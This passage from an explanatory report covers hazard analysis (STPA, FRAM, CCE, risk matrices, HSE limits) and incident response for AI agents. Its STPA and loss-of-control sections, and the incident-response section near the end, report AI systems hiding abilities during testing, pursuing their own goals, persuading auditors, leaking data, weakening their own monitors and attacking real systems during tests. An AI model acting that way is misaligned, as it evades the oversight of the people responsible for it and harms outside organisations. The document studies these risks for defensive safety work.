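AI can also weaken a barrier without controlling any equipment. Markussen and colleagues warn that companies may use AI predictions to justify testing equipment less often, so that dangerous faults stay hidden for longer. If a switch fails at a steady rate and only a test reveals the failure, doubling the time between tests roughly doubles the chance that the switch will not work when needed. For the depot's switch, that chance would rise from 8 to 16 in 1,000. With the wiring included, the trip would fail 18 times in 1,000 instead of 10, so an AI maintenance planner that never sends a command to the pump could make overfills 1.8 times as frequent (illustrative figures).

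Ringstad and colleagues presented a framework for such cases at ESREL 2025, a European conference on safety and reliability. They distinguish three roles for AI:

- It can be a technical part of a barrier, for example by shutting down equipment.
- It can affect how well technical barriers work, for example by looking for signs that they are deteriorating.
- It can affect how well people perform safety-critical tasks, for example by diagnosing a fault when a control room is flooded with alarms.

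AI can help or harm in each role. The analyst considers technical causes such as outdated training data, human ones such as over-reliance, and organisational ones such as unclear responsibilities. The framework's main advantage is that it evaluates AI together with the barriers of a particular installation. Ringstad and colleagues criticise the alternatives for either testing a model's predictions under laboratory conditions or setting so many requirements that companies struggle to comply. But they don't test their framework on an installation, and they acknowledge that it still needs practical tools.

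The three roles also leave out AI that runs the process, like the depot's agent, which is neither a barrier nor an aid to one. The barriers have to stop the agent's mistakes. In a bow-tie for the depot, these mistakes belong among the causes on the left, and the analyst has to estimate how often they will occur before deciding whether the barriers are sufficient.

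## Finding unsafe control when nothing has broken

A tank at the depot can overflow even when every device and person does the right thing, for example when an operator drains a higher tank into the one the agent is filling. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such accidents in advance. It is based on Leveson's idea that accidents come from inadequate control, and she and John Thomas, an engineer at MIT, set out the procedure in a 2018 handbook. The analyst lists the losses and hazards, maps who controls what, looks for circumstances in which each command would be dangerous, and works out how those circumstances could arise, with or without a broken part.

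### Hazards and the control structure

The depot already has its list of losses, so the rest of the first step is to name the hazards. For a fuel transfer, three matter most:

- H1: Fuel keeps flowing into a full tank. This can lead to deaths, polluted groundwater and the destruction of the depot.
- H2: Fuel flows into a tank that holds a different fuel. This spoils the batch.
- H3: Pressure in the incoming pipe exceeds its limit. The pipe can then burst and spill fuel.

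Negating a hazard gives a safety constraint, a condition that the system must always meet. For H1, the constraint is that no fuel may flow into a full tank. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), the slides from a workshop given by MIT and Google staff, adds a second constraint for each hazard, which states what must happen if the first is violated. At the depot, the second constraint could be that someone who can stop the flow must learn of the problem at once.

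The second step is to draw the control structure, a map of who or what controls each process, through what actions and with what feedback. The table shows a simple control structure for the depot.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Depot manager | Sets the agent's permissions and target levels | Monthly report of delay charges |
| AI vendor | Updates the agent's model | Logs of the agent's commands |
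| Operator | Stops the pump by hand; drains one tank into another | Gauge readings and the agent's plan, on a screen |
| Agent | Starts and stops transfers | Gauge readings and the delivery schedule |
| High-level switch | Trips the pump | Contact with fuel near the top of the tank |
| Pipeline company | Raises, lowers or stops the flow into the depot | The delivery schedule |

The feedback column shows where a controller's process model, its picture of what the process is doing, could be wrong. The manager sees what the agent's caution costs but not how close the tanks come to overflowing. The agent gets no signal from hand-operated valves, so it can't detect when another tank is draining into the one it is filling. Nobody tells the pipeline company when the pump stops.

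### The command "stop transfer"

An unsafe control action is an action that leads to a hazard because a controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it or holds it for the wrong length of time. In the third step, the analyst checks every command for all four possibilities and writes down the circumstances and the hazard each time. For the agent's command "stop transfer", the results could look like this:

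| How the command is unsafe | At the depot | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The agent doesn't stop the transfer when the tank reaches its target level | H1 |
| Given | The agent stops the transfer while the pipeline company is still sending fuel and no other tank is open | H3 |
| Mistimed | The agent stops the transfer more than 20 minutes after the tank reaches its target level (illustrative) | H1 |
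| Held for the wrong time | The agent lifts the stop, and the pump restarts before anyone has lowered the level | H1 |

Stopping the pump can lead to a burst pipe if the pipeline company keeps sending fuel, though the analyses in the earlier sections treated it as safe. The high-level switch also stops the pump, so this barrier against overflow can cause H3 by working correctly.

The 20-minute limit comes from the earlier example, in which the tank overflows if the level rises an illustrative 40 centimetres above the target. If the pipeline company raised the flow, a command that used to arrive in time could arrive too late, even though nobody had changed the agent.

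The analyst then checks the commands of the people above the agent in the same way:

- The manager raises the agent's target level while a test of the high-level switch is overdue.
- The manager leaves the agent in charge of transfers after operators report a sticking gauge.
- The vendor installs an update during a transfer, and the agent restarts with no record that the pump is running.
- The vendor adapts the agent to a new type of gauge only after the depot has started using it.

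All four can lead to H1, and none of them would appear in an analysis of the agent alone.

### Why the tank keeps filling

The last step is to find scenarios that explain each unsafe control action. Thomas and colleagues sort them into four classes according to where the control loop goes wrong. If a tank at the depot keeps filling past its target level, the classes suggest these explanations:

- The agent has correct feedback but doesn't act on it. The gauge shows the target level, but the manager has allowed the agent to exceed it to avoid a delay charge.
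- The feedback is wrong. The gauge has stuck.
- The agent gives the command, but the command doesn't reach the pump. The network has failed, or an operator's manual start overrides the agent's stop.
- The command reaches the pump, but the process doesn't respond as intended. The pump stops, and fuel keeps running downhill from the higher tank.

The table of failure modes did not include the downhill flow from the higher tank. An STPA analyst has to ask how a tank could keep filling after a correct stop command, and that flow is an obvious answer for anyone who knows the site.

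The analyst also traces the scenarios up the control structure. The manager let the agent exceed the target because the monthly report showed only delay charges. The vendor never tested the agent on two connected tanks because the logs contain the agent's commands but not the positions of hand-operated valves. Working from these scenarios, the team could write three constraints:

1. "Stop transfer" and the high-level trip must close every route by which fuel can enter the tank, including the valves between tanks.
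2. Whenever the pump stops, the pipeline company must stop its flow, or the depot must open another tank, before the pressure in the incoming pipe reaches its limit.
3. Nobody may change the agent's model, permissions or target levels during a transfer, and the manager may not raise a target level while a switch test is overdue.

The first constraint makes the second more urgent because closing the valves leaves the incoming fuel nowhere to go. The team should therefore repeat the analysis after adding any safeguard.

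### Google's experience

Google first used STPA in 2020, according to conference slides published by the computing association USENIX (2025). Its engineers had commonly looked for hazards by studying past outages for patterns, according to an earlier USENIX article. That works less well for new kinds of outages. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) says that most of the outages nobody is looking for come from interactions between parts of a system, even when everything works to specification.

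In an example from Thomas and colleagues' workshop, a new version of an online service is causing errors, so an engineer orders a return to the previous version. The service doesn't carry out the order because another engineer has made an emergency repair by hand, and a safety check prevents the system from overwriting such repairs. The order and the check are both sensible, but together they leave the faulty version running.

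Two engineers worked part-time for five months on Google's pilot study. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, quotes Google's conclusion that the same analysis, done at the start, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. In a later project, engineers took 26 hours to find seven critical flaws in a design that Google had already approved and was ready to release. Thomas and colleagues, who report this result, say that fixing the flaws prevented a major outage for all users in a region.

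Nobody can check whether a prevented outage would otherwise have happened. A more persuasive claim on the slides is that engineers using STPA several times identified critical flaws weeks before those flaws caused a major outage. Those warnings were right, though evidently nobody acted on them in time. The slides give no count of the other flaws that were rated critical but never caused trouble, and the presenters have an interest in the method's success because they use and teach it.

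### Applications to AI

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tested whether STPA needs major changes before people can use it on AI. They analysed a model that warns of infection in premature babies, a learning system that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. STPA's steps carried over with few changes, and the researchers turned their experience into a guide called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) for people with no training in system safety.

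The biggest change was that the researchers included losses such as privacy, creativity and diversity, as well as injury and poor performance. The unsafe control actions included malfunctions, such as a pump that releases too little insulin, as well as poor design decisions, misuse and bad communication. In all three cases, a common cause was missing feedback between teams. The people who build a model, for example, often have no contact with those who collected its data.

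They observe that doctors control how the infection warning is used if the hospital lets them ignore it. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the warning system controls part of what they do and belongs above them in the control structure. The same distinction applies to the depot, where an operator who may overrule the agent has a different place in the control structure from one who must follow its plan.

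Rismani and colleagues say that PHASE helps analysts study the whole system, include social harms, trace each harm to someone who can prevent it, and watch for new hazards. These claims are mostly their own reflections on using the method. They didn't test whether other analysts would find more hazards with PHASE than without it.

Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent, so other models and a human auditor check its work. Mylius listed 18 hazards and analyzed one, the agent sending secret data outside the company. In one scenario, the responsible team detects an attempted leak but delays the shutdown because the research is urgent and the security staff lack the authority to insist. In another, the agent persuades the auditor to approve suspicious work. The method also finds ordinary failures, such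 as the software bug behind a third scenario.

Mylius concludes that STPA can reveal causes that unstructured methods may miss. The evidence is weak because he compared his results with a published outline of a safety argument that was never meant to be complete. He also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

STPA is only as good as the analyst's ideas about what could go wrong in step four, and AI offers some unfamiliar possibilities. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, therefore wrote a table of prompts for that step. Loss of control here means that people can no longer keep an AI system, or a larger system that contains it, within safe limits. Their prompts include these possibilities:

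- The people in charge underestimate what the AI can do, perhaps because it hid its abilities during testing.
- The AI acts faster than they can respond.
- They know they should switch it off but depend on it too much to do so.
- They relax the rules because no accident has happened yet.
- The AI pursues its own goals and obeys commands only when they don't interfere with those goals.

Barrett and colleagues tried the prompts on an invented example, an intelligence agency whose AI agent watches chat messages for bomb threats. They found the table easy to use and many of its rows relevant, but they had written both the table and the example. The prompts also cover only cases where people control a process that contains an AI. At the depot, they apply to the manager's control of the agent but not to the agent's control of the pump.

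Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether the approach would work for an AI far more capable than people. They argue that even if nobody could control such a system, trying to draw its control structure could show the designers that they shouldn't build it.

### STECA and FRAM at an AI laboratory

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) combines STPA with two related methods to study a coding agent that works inside an AI laboratory and can change the laboratory's own software. The laboratory is a generic example based on AI companies' public documents, current law and research.

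Carlucci and colleagues used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to check the plan for the laboratory. In STECA, the analyst starts with a document that describes how people intend to run a system and extracts every controller, command and feedback channel. The analyst then checks whether each control loop is complete, whether someone has each safety responsibility, and whether the controllers coordinate. AI companies don't publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from public sources. They found about 50 points to question. Four tasks had no named owner: maintaining the policy on what the agent may access, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents to the regulator. The sources also described automatic restrictions on the agent but didn't identify who updates the rules behind them.

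Carlucci and colleagues point out that a task with no publicly named owner may still have one inside a company. They also say that a named officer can expand the use of a model but that nobody has the matching power to reduce it. This finding is weaker, because in their own table of controllers the same officer makes decisions that can restrict how widely the company uses a model.

The STPA used a simple control structure with a safety team, a software engineer, the agent and the company's code. In one unsafe control action, the safety team shuts down the agent after it has done harm. The team may have been waiting for approval, or the warning may have reached it late. In both cases the shutdown command works, but monitoring and decisions are too slow to keep up with the agent.

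The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by Erik Hollnagel, deals with the ordinary variation in people's work. The analyst divides the work into functions, such as writing code or reviewing it, and describes what each function needs, produces and depends on. The analyst then asks what happens if several functions vary at the same time, each within acceptable limits. At the depot, suppose the manager raises the target level by 10 centimetres and the pipeline company raises the flow by a fifth. If the agent fails to stop the pump, the tank now overflows after 12.5 minutes instead of 20. An operator who checks the screen every 15 minutes, as the rules require, can miss the whole event. Each change looked harmless, and nobody broke a rule. (All these figures are illustrative.)

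Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM to describe how safeguards at the laboratory could drift. Exceptions to the rules accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the same number of reviewers must check more and more code. The same pressure to work faster drives all these changes, so the safeguards weaken together. An upgrade to a more capable model can also make the safeguards inadequate, and much more suddenly. Reviewers may also lose some independence if they read the agent's explanation of its code before they judge the code.

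Carlucci and colleagues did not observe this drift at a real laboratory. They had only descriptions of how the work should be done, whereas FRAM is meant for work as people actually do it. FRAM also assumes that everyone is trying to do a good job, so it isn't suited to an agent that deliberately evades its safeguards.

### What the analysis costs

The amount of work can grow quickly. Carlucci and colleagues obtained about 250 scenarios from a control structure with only seven commands. That was too many to use, so they condensed them into roughly 30 types. They had one language model write the scenarios and a separate copy sort them, and they warn that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered. Collecting information also takes time. Rismani and colleagues needed eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people for the image generators alone. Google needs more people who can apply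 the method, so it developed its own training course. Mylius expects someone already working in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks.

The result depends on the analyst, and Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts with the same sources would draw a different control structure and find different hazards. The method doesn't remove the analyst's judgements, but it makes them visible so that others can challenge them. At the depot, an analyst who left the hand-operated valves out of the control structure could easily miss the downhill flow. Barrett and colleagues say that no method of hazard analysis can guarantee completeness, although the USENIX slides promise a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss".

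Outsiders have a harder problem because they can't check whether the control structure matches the organisation. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule-based program that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The city describes the program in a public register of algorithms. The researchers worked with eight people from the city administration, civil society groups and the offices of municipal ombudsmen, who handle citizens' complaints. These participants helped them identify hazards they couldn't have found from the register alone, including people losing benefits and having no way to contest a wrong decision.

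Full publication would be risky for AI laboratories, because details of their safeguards could help an attacker. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies publish summary figures, such as how much code each reviewer handles, and give the full data to an auditor in confidence. A reviewer of the depot's analysis could similarly ask for the record of changes to the agent's permissions and compare it with the control structure.

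STPA also doesn't rank its findings by likelihood. Carlucci and colleagues left theirs unranked because they had no data on how often anything happens. Mylius suggests concentrating on the hazards that worry people most, but this doesn't help the depot's team choose between scenarios that all end in an overflow. To do that, the team has to go back to counting how often things happen.

Suppose the depot's records show that operators drain a higher tank during 1 fill in 1,000, which is as often as the agent misjudges the level. Suppose also that the tank overflows unless an operator notices, and that operators notice 9 times out of 10. With 500 fills a year, this would cause 0.05 overfills a year, or one every 20 years. That is 100 times the rate in the fault tree for the agent's own mistakes, because the high-level trip offers no protection against fuel that the pump isn't moving. (All these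 figures are illustrative.)

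## Judging whether the risk is acceptable

The depot's managers now know how an overflow could happen and roughly how often. Somebody has to decide whether the risk is low enough to let the agent run the pump. Many organisations make such decisions with a risk matrix, a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other. Each cell has a priority, often shown in red, yellow or green.

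### The faults of the risk matrix

Risk matrices are popular because they are simple and need little data. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined their mathematics and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (e.g. fewer than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

A risk matrix can give very different risks the same rating. Suppose its lowest likelihood row covers everything rarer than once in 10,000 years. A depot expects an explosion once in 200,000 years if the operator's screen shows the gauge reading, and once in 22,000 years if it shows an AI agent's own estimate (illustrative figures). Both risks go in the same cell, so managers using the matrix would see no reason to reject a screen that makes explosions about nine times as frequent.

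A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose the depot calls a yearly chance high if it is above 50% and a loss high if it is above $500,000. A risk is medium if one of the two is high, and low if neither is. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Average loss per year | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiled batch | 60% | $150,000 | $90,000 | Medium |
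| Damaged pump | 40% | $350,000 | $140,000 | Low |
| Burst hose | 15% | $600,000 | $90,000 | Medium |

The damaged pump costs the most and gets the lowest rating. The matrix is wrong both times it compares the pump with another risk, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time on average. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" when the more severe risks are less frequent, as they are here. The blog Eight to Late (2009), which explains his proof, notes that ranking errors can occur even when frequency and severity are unrelated. In industrial safety they usually are related, since small spills are more common than explosions.

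Some companies rank the cells by multiplying their severity and likelihood scores, and the ranking can then depend on which end of the scale they call 1. A review of 30 petroleum papers, summarised by the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), describes this problem. Suppose two hazards are scored on five-point scales where 5 is worst. One has a severity of 4 and a likelihood of 2, which gives 8. The other has 3 for both, which gives 9, so it ranks as worse. If 1 is worst instead, the products are still 8 (2 × 4) and 9 (3 × 3), but a lower product now means a higher risk, so the first hazard ranks as worse.

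Cox recommends using risk matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them. A matrix can help a team do a first sort of a long list of risks, but it is a poor basis for accepting a risk that could kill people.

### Britain's limits for the risk of death

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats this as equivalent to making risks as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, divides risks into three regions according to one person's chance of being killed in a year:

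- Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, the risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons.
- Below 1 in a million, it is broadly acceptable, and the regulator would not usually ask for more.
- In between, it is tolerable only if it is ALARP and the company reviews it periodically.

A separate criterion covers large accidents. An accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

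HSE calls these figures guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite". Even in British construction, the death rate in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers. The consultancy Risktec considers that limit quite lenient for oil and petrochemical plants, because it approximates the risk to groups such as miners and deep-sea fishermen. Public concern can also be a reason to act when the risk is low. Gas in the home killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, but HSE still took enforcement action because some victims were tenants whose landlords had skipped cheap safety checks.

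An explosion frequency can't be compared with these limits directly, because an explosion doesn't kill everyone who ever visits the site. The conversion is:

Person's yearly risk of death = explosions per year × chance that the person is there × chance that the explosion kills someone who is there

Suppose a depot worker is on site for a fifth of the year and has an even chance of surviving an explosion. With 5 explosions in a million years, the worker's risk of being killed is 0.000005 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1 in 2 million a year. A neighbour who is at home half the time and would be killed there by 1 explosion in 10 has a risk of 1 in 4 million a year. (The figures are illustrative.) Both risks are broadly acceptable if the explosion frequency is right and the other dangers of the job are counted separately. The worker's figure also assumes that an explosion is equally likely whether or not the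 worker is there. It would be higher if operators walked out to the tank whenever an alarm sounded.

### How shared causes change the verdict

The table repeats the conversion with different assumptions about what the barriers have in common. In every row, the agent misjudges the level in 1 fill out of 1,000. All the figures are illustrative.

| Assumption | Explosions in a million years | Worker's yearly risk | Neighbour's yearly risk | Region |
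|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers fail independently | 5 | 1 in 2,000,000 | 1 in 4,000,000 | Broadly acceptable |
| Gas detectors and high-level trip share wiring | 14 | 1 in 710,000 | 1 in 1,400,000 | Tolerable if ALARP |
| Screen shows the agent's estimate | 45 | 1 in 220,000 | 1 in 440,000 | Tolerable if ALARP |
| Gauge sticks in one fill a year and misleads both agent and operator | 105 | 1 in 95,000 | 1 in 190,000 | Tolerable if ALARP |
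| As above, and one time in ten the technician who serviced the gauge has also left the switch disabled | 1,095 | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 18,000 | Tolerable if ALARP |
| Operators drain a higher tank into the one being filled, in 1 fill out of 1,000 | 5,005 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 4,000 | Unacceptable |

None of the automatic barriers helps in the last row, because they all act on the pump. The worker's risk is still within the limit, but the neighbour's is two and a half times the limit for the public. If 1 explosion in 10 killed 50 people or more, such an accident would occur about once in 2,000 years, which is also more often than the criterion for large accidents allows.

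The verdict has changed from broadly acceptable to unacceptable, even though the agent is the same. A reviewer should therefore ask for the assumptions about shared causes before looking at the agent's test results.

### When has a company done enough?

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, told operators of major-hazard sites to ask two questions about risks in the middle region: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" Cost is a valid answer to the second only if it is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It also mentioned a suggestion that companies might have to spend up to ten times the benefit when the risk is near the upper limit.

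Suppose separate wiring for the gas detectors costs £50,000 and lasts 20 years. It prevents 9 explosions in a million years. If each kills five people on average, the deaths prevented are worth about £74 a year, or £1,500 over 20 years. Even multiplied by ten, that is only £15,000, so the depot could refuse to pay. But the guidance also allows for benefits such as avoided clean-up costs and damage to assets. If an explosion costs £1 billion, roughly what Buncefield cost, the wiring saves another £9,000 a year, or £180,000 over its life, and pays for itself. (Apart from the value of a prevented death and the factor of ten, all these figures are illustrative.)

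The depot can't use such a calculation to avoid established good practice, which HSE expects as a minimum regardless of the estimated risk. It also has to count any danger that a safeguard shifts to other people. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE gives the example of replacing bulk storage with drums, which protects people outside the site but endangers the workers who change the drums. Posting someone beside the tanks to watch for overflows would similarly endanger that person.

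### The dispute over likelihood

Leveson holds that nobody can know the likelihood of an accident in such systems, and that designers should work from the worst credible consequence instead. The English reactor case supports her view. Engineers can measure how fast a valve wears out, but the faulty rule there had no failure rate to measure, because the computer followed it correctly.

HSE partly agrees with her. It gives more weight to consequences when the uncertainty is large, as with the release of genetically modified organisms, and warns that numerical estimates used alone can mislead. But it also reports the objection that worst cases may bear little resemblance to reality, so regulators who base decisions on them would overestimate risks, alarm the public and impose costs out of proportion to the benefit.

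Supporters of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely accidents are and how severe they would be, want to adapt it to AI. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) accept that the classical version doesn't fit, and compare assessing modern AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. In their framework, the assessor examines the system's capabilities, its specialised knowledge, its "affordances" (the connections and surroundings that let it act) and the parts of society it could affect. The assessor imagines each one at its highest plausible level while holding the others fixed, asks what new harm becomes possible, and traces the steps that would lead to it.

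For the depot, this would include asking what the agent could do if its vendor also connected it to the valves between tanks. The framework separates harms due to incompetence, such as misreading a gauge, from harms due to competence. An agent that learned to avoid delay charges by filling tanks above the target would cause the second kind. Ordinary tests tend to miss harms of the second kind because the agent is succeeding at something.

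The assessor then assigns likelihood and severity to broad bands, such as powers of ten, and records the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately prefer breadth to precision, accepting "a mediocre answer to the right question". Bands reflect the uncertainty better than a single figure when the estimates for one depot range from 5 to 5,005 explosions in a million years. But they share some of the matrix's faults. A band from 10 to 100 explosions in a million years would contain the estimates for both the shared wiring and the redesigned screen, though one makes explosions three times as frequent as the other.

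Jackson and colleagues argue that governments and companies need numbers to compare risks, judge whether a safeguard is worth having, and enforce thresholds. California's law on advanced AI, as they describe it, defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Unlike the British criterion, this definition sets a size of harm without setting the frequency at which it becomes intolerable. Jackson and colleagues add that building a model helps even before anyone puts numbers in it, because it exposes assumptions and missing evidence.

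Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, which is "rarely justified". For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Correcting this is laborious, since 5 parameters have 10 pairs that might be correlated and 10 parameters have 45. Nobody can check the models against outcomes, because the catastrophes they describe haven't happened. And since each model covers only some of the ways to cause harm, many estimates are lower bounds. Jackson and colleagues think a lower bound may be good enough for setting priorities but not for showing that a system is below a safety threshold.

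They suggest building several models with different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly damage but identify the same safeguard as the most helpful, and that shared result may matter more than the exact figures. The comparison of the depot's two screens supports this, because it holds whatever the agent's failure rate. But omitting a path from a model can distort the priorities as well as the figures. Based on the fault tree, the high-level switch seemed the place to spend money, but the tree's calculation left out the downhill flow, which causes a thousand times as many explosions.

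Leveson's objection is therefore strongest against using a low number as permission to operate. It is weaker against using numbers to compare designs, because worst consequences alone aren't enough to compare them. An explosion, a polluted aquifer and the destruction of the depot are all catastrophic, and managers still have to decide what to fix first.

### Starting from the worst event

Idaho National Laboratory, a research centre of the US Department of Energy, has a method that avoids estimating how often a digital system will fail. Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE) protects power grids, pipelines and similar infrastructure from sabotage by skilled hackers. Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering* states its starting assumption, that a network targeted by a determined adversary "can and will be penetrated". CCE has four steps:

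1. Choose the few events that must not happen. An electricity company can cope with ordinary storm damage, so it might choose the loss of power to a large share of its customers for more than two days.
2. Find the equipment, software and exchanges of information on which those events depend.
3. Plan the attack as an adversary would, including the access and knowledge it would need.
4. Remove or break the path, preferably by a physical change that takes digital devices out of it.

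The laboratory's researchers developed CCE after years of finding and closing security gaps convinced them that nobody could close them all. *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) describes work with a natural gas company that wanted to know how an attacker could cut the supply to power stations. The team examined thousands of miles of pipeline and narrowed the problem to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices. Oberhaus calls the first trial, at Florida Power and Light, a success. This is the laboratory's own account, and it doesn't include the number of attacks prevented.

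### Assuming that the agent will fail

The same reasoning works for an AI agent if the analyst assumes it will give the worst possible command at the worst moment. The analyst doesn't need to know whether the cause would be a bad update, a hacker or the agent's own aims. At the depot, the event to prevent is fuel entering a full tank. The agent can leave the pump running, choose a tank that is nearly full, and show the operator a false level. The analyst should also check whether the agent can silence alarms, change the trip setting or postpone a test of the switch, and remove any such permission.

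The depot could then fit each tank with a mechanical float valve that closes when the fuel gets too high. The valve has no software for the agent to reach, and it stops fuel from another tank as well as from the pump. When closed, it would also block the incoming pipeline, so the depot would need a pressure relief valve leading to an empty tank.

The depot still has to estimate probabilities, because a float can stick. Suppose the float valve and the high-level trip each fail 1 time in 100 and share no cause of failure. One attempt by the agent to overfill a tank would then succeed 1 time in 10,000, and an agent that tried in all 500 fills a year would cause an overflow about once in 20 years. These figures are all illustrative. The depot should therefore take the agent off the pump the first time the high-level trip activates, and keep it off until somebody has found the reason. The decision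 now depends on failure rates for floats and switches, which have service records, rather than on a failure rate for the agent.

CCE is expensive. Oberhaus reports over $40 million in federal funding since 2018 and more than 35 engagements with utilities and defence sites. That comes to roughly $1 million per engagement, though some of the money presumably paid for other work. A small depot could do a simpler version itself, but it would still have to buy the valves and pay for the deliveries they interrupt by mistake. Focusing on the worst events can also lead analysts to neglect lesser ones. At the depot, small spills and unfair treatment of operators would probably not make the list.

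The method also depends on having a safe physical state to fall back on, which some systems, such as floating drilling rigs, don't have. If an agent has access to confidential files, the company can't undo a leak. The nearest equivalent to the method is to keep the agent on computers with no outside connection, or to let it see only data whose loss the company could bear. Both make the agent less useful. An agent that advises doctors can cause harm through many separate decisions that each look reasonable, so there is no single place to block the harm.

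If engineers can't remove the path and the worst event is a catastrophe, the remaining choice is whether to give the agent that job at all. HSE's framework allows for withholding the job, since it requires regulators to consider banning an activity whose benefits can't justify its risks.

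## Preserving evidence, reporting and deciding who investigates

Even after a careful hazard analysis, an AI system can fail in a way nobody listed, or a risk that managers accepted can lead to an accident. The people on duty then have to stop the harm, and what they do in the first hour also determines how much investigators can learn later.

With software, the quickest way to stop the harm often destroys the evidence. Engineers can end an AI agent's session, wipe the machine it ran on and go back to an older version of the model. Afterwards it may be impossible to establish what the agent saw or did. A safer order is:

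1. Take away the agent's power to act by cutting its network connection and revoking its passwords and access tokens. If an abrupt stop is dangerous in itself, a person or a second control system has to take over first.
2. Copy the machine's memory, files and logs before anyone rebuilds it.
3. Suspend the automatic deletion of logs and automatic updates to the model.
4. Check whether similar agents have done the same thing, and whether this one left anything behind, such as a published program or a new account.
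5. Warn outsiders whose systems the agent touched, because their logs may expire soon.

Disconnecting one machine may not be enough to stop an AI agent, because an agent that works through many tools and connected services can carry on after its host is cut off. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, where more than 400 participants discussed this problem.

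### What to keep

The table lists the main records. A tool call is a model's request to run a program or use an outside service.

| Record | What it can settle | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Whether an update changed the behaviour | The vendor replaces or retires the version |
| Instructions, and everything else the agent read | Whether an outsider planted a command | Web pages change after the event |
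| Tool calls, including blocked ones | What the agent did and what it tried to do | The log keeps only successful calls |
| Permissions and passwords | What the agent could have reached | Staff revoke them without noting what they were |
| Sensor readings and network traffic | What happened outside the model | Newer data overwrite them |
| Operators' actions, and what their screens showed | What people knew and when they could have stepped in | Memories fade, and screens leave no record |

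An organisation that uses an AI system may hold only some of these records. Participants in the NIST workshop noted that model providers, cloud companies and resellers may control the rest, and wanted contracts to include audit rights and commitments to provide evidence. A hospital or depot has to negotiate these terms before an accident, because afterwards the vendor may have reasons to refuse.

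MeriTalk reports that workshop participants saw a tension between saving prompts, outputs and tool records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. A hospital's prompts, for instance, contain details about patients. One compromise is to store the full record under restricted access and delete it on a fixed date unless somebody reports an incident first.

### Building the timeline

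Investigators next put the records in chronological order, noting the source of each entry and correcting for clocks that disagree. At Buncefield, for example, the stuck gauge showed a constant level while petrol was still flowing into the tank. Only a second source, such as the flow in the pipeline, reveals the error.

The best sources for an AI agent's timeline are those the agent can't alter. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends using logs from the systems that received the agent's requests. It notes that agents have weakened their own monitors, and advises treating an agent's account of itself as "just a claim, not evidence".

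Logs are useful only if someone collects and reads them. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests should have run offline, but a configuration mistake left them connected to the internet. A congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar asks whether anyone noticed unexpected outgoing traffic before 23 July, whether network logs existed, and who was responsible for reviewing them. The letter repeats one of these questions, already asked in August, because Anthropic's reply did not address it.

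### Replaying the event

Investigators can't rerun a physical failure such as a burst pipe, but they can restart an AI model from any point in its transcript, the record of what it read, wrote and did. They should do this on a closed system, so that the replay can't repeat the harm, and they should do it many times, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. If a model repeats a harmful action in 30% of replays, for example, investigators who run one replay will miss it 70% of the time, while those who run ten will miss it about 3% of the time.

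The workshop participants considered this variation an obstacle because it makes incidents hard to reproduce. But variation across replays can also show whether an outcome was typical. When Anthropic replayed its incidents, one model that had originally stopped its attack when it realised the target was real kept attacking in most of the replays. The original outcome may have been luck, and an investigator who read only the original transcript would have judged the model too favourably.

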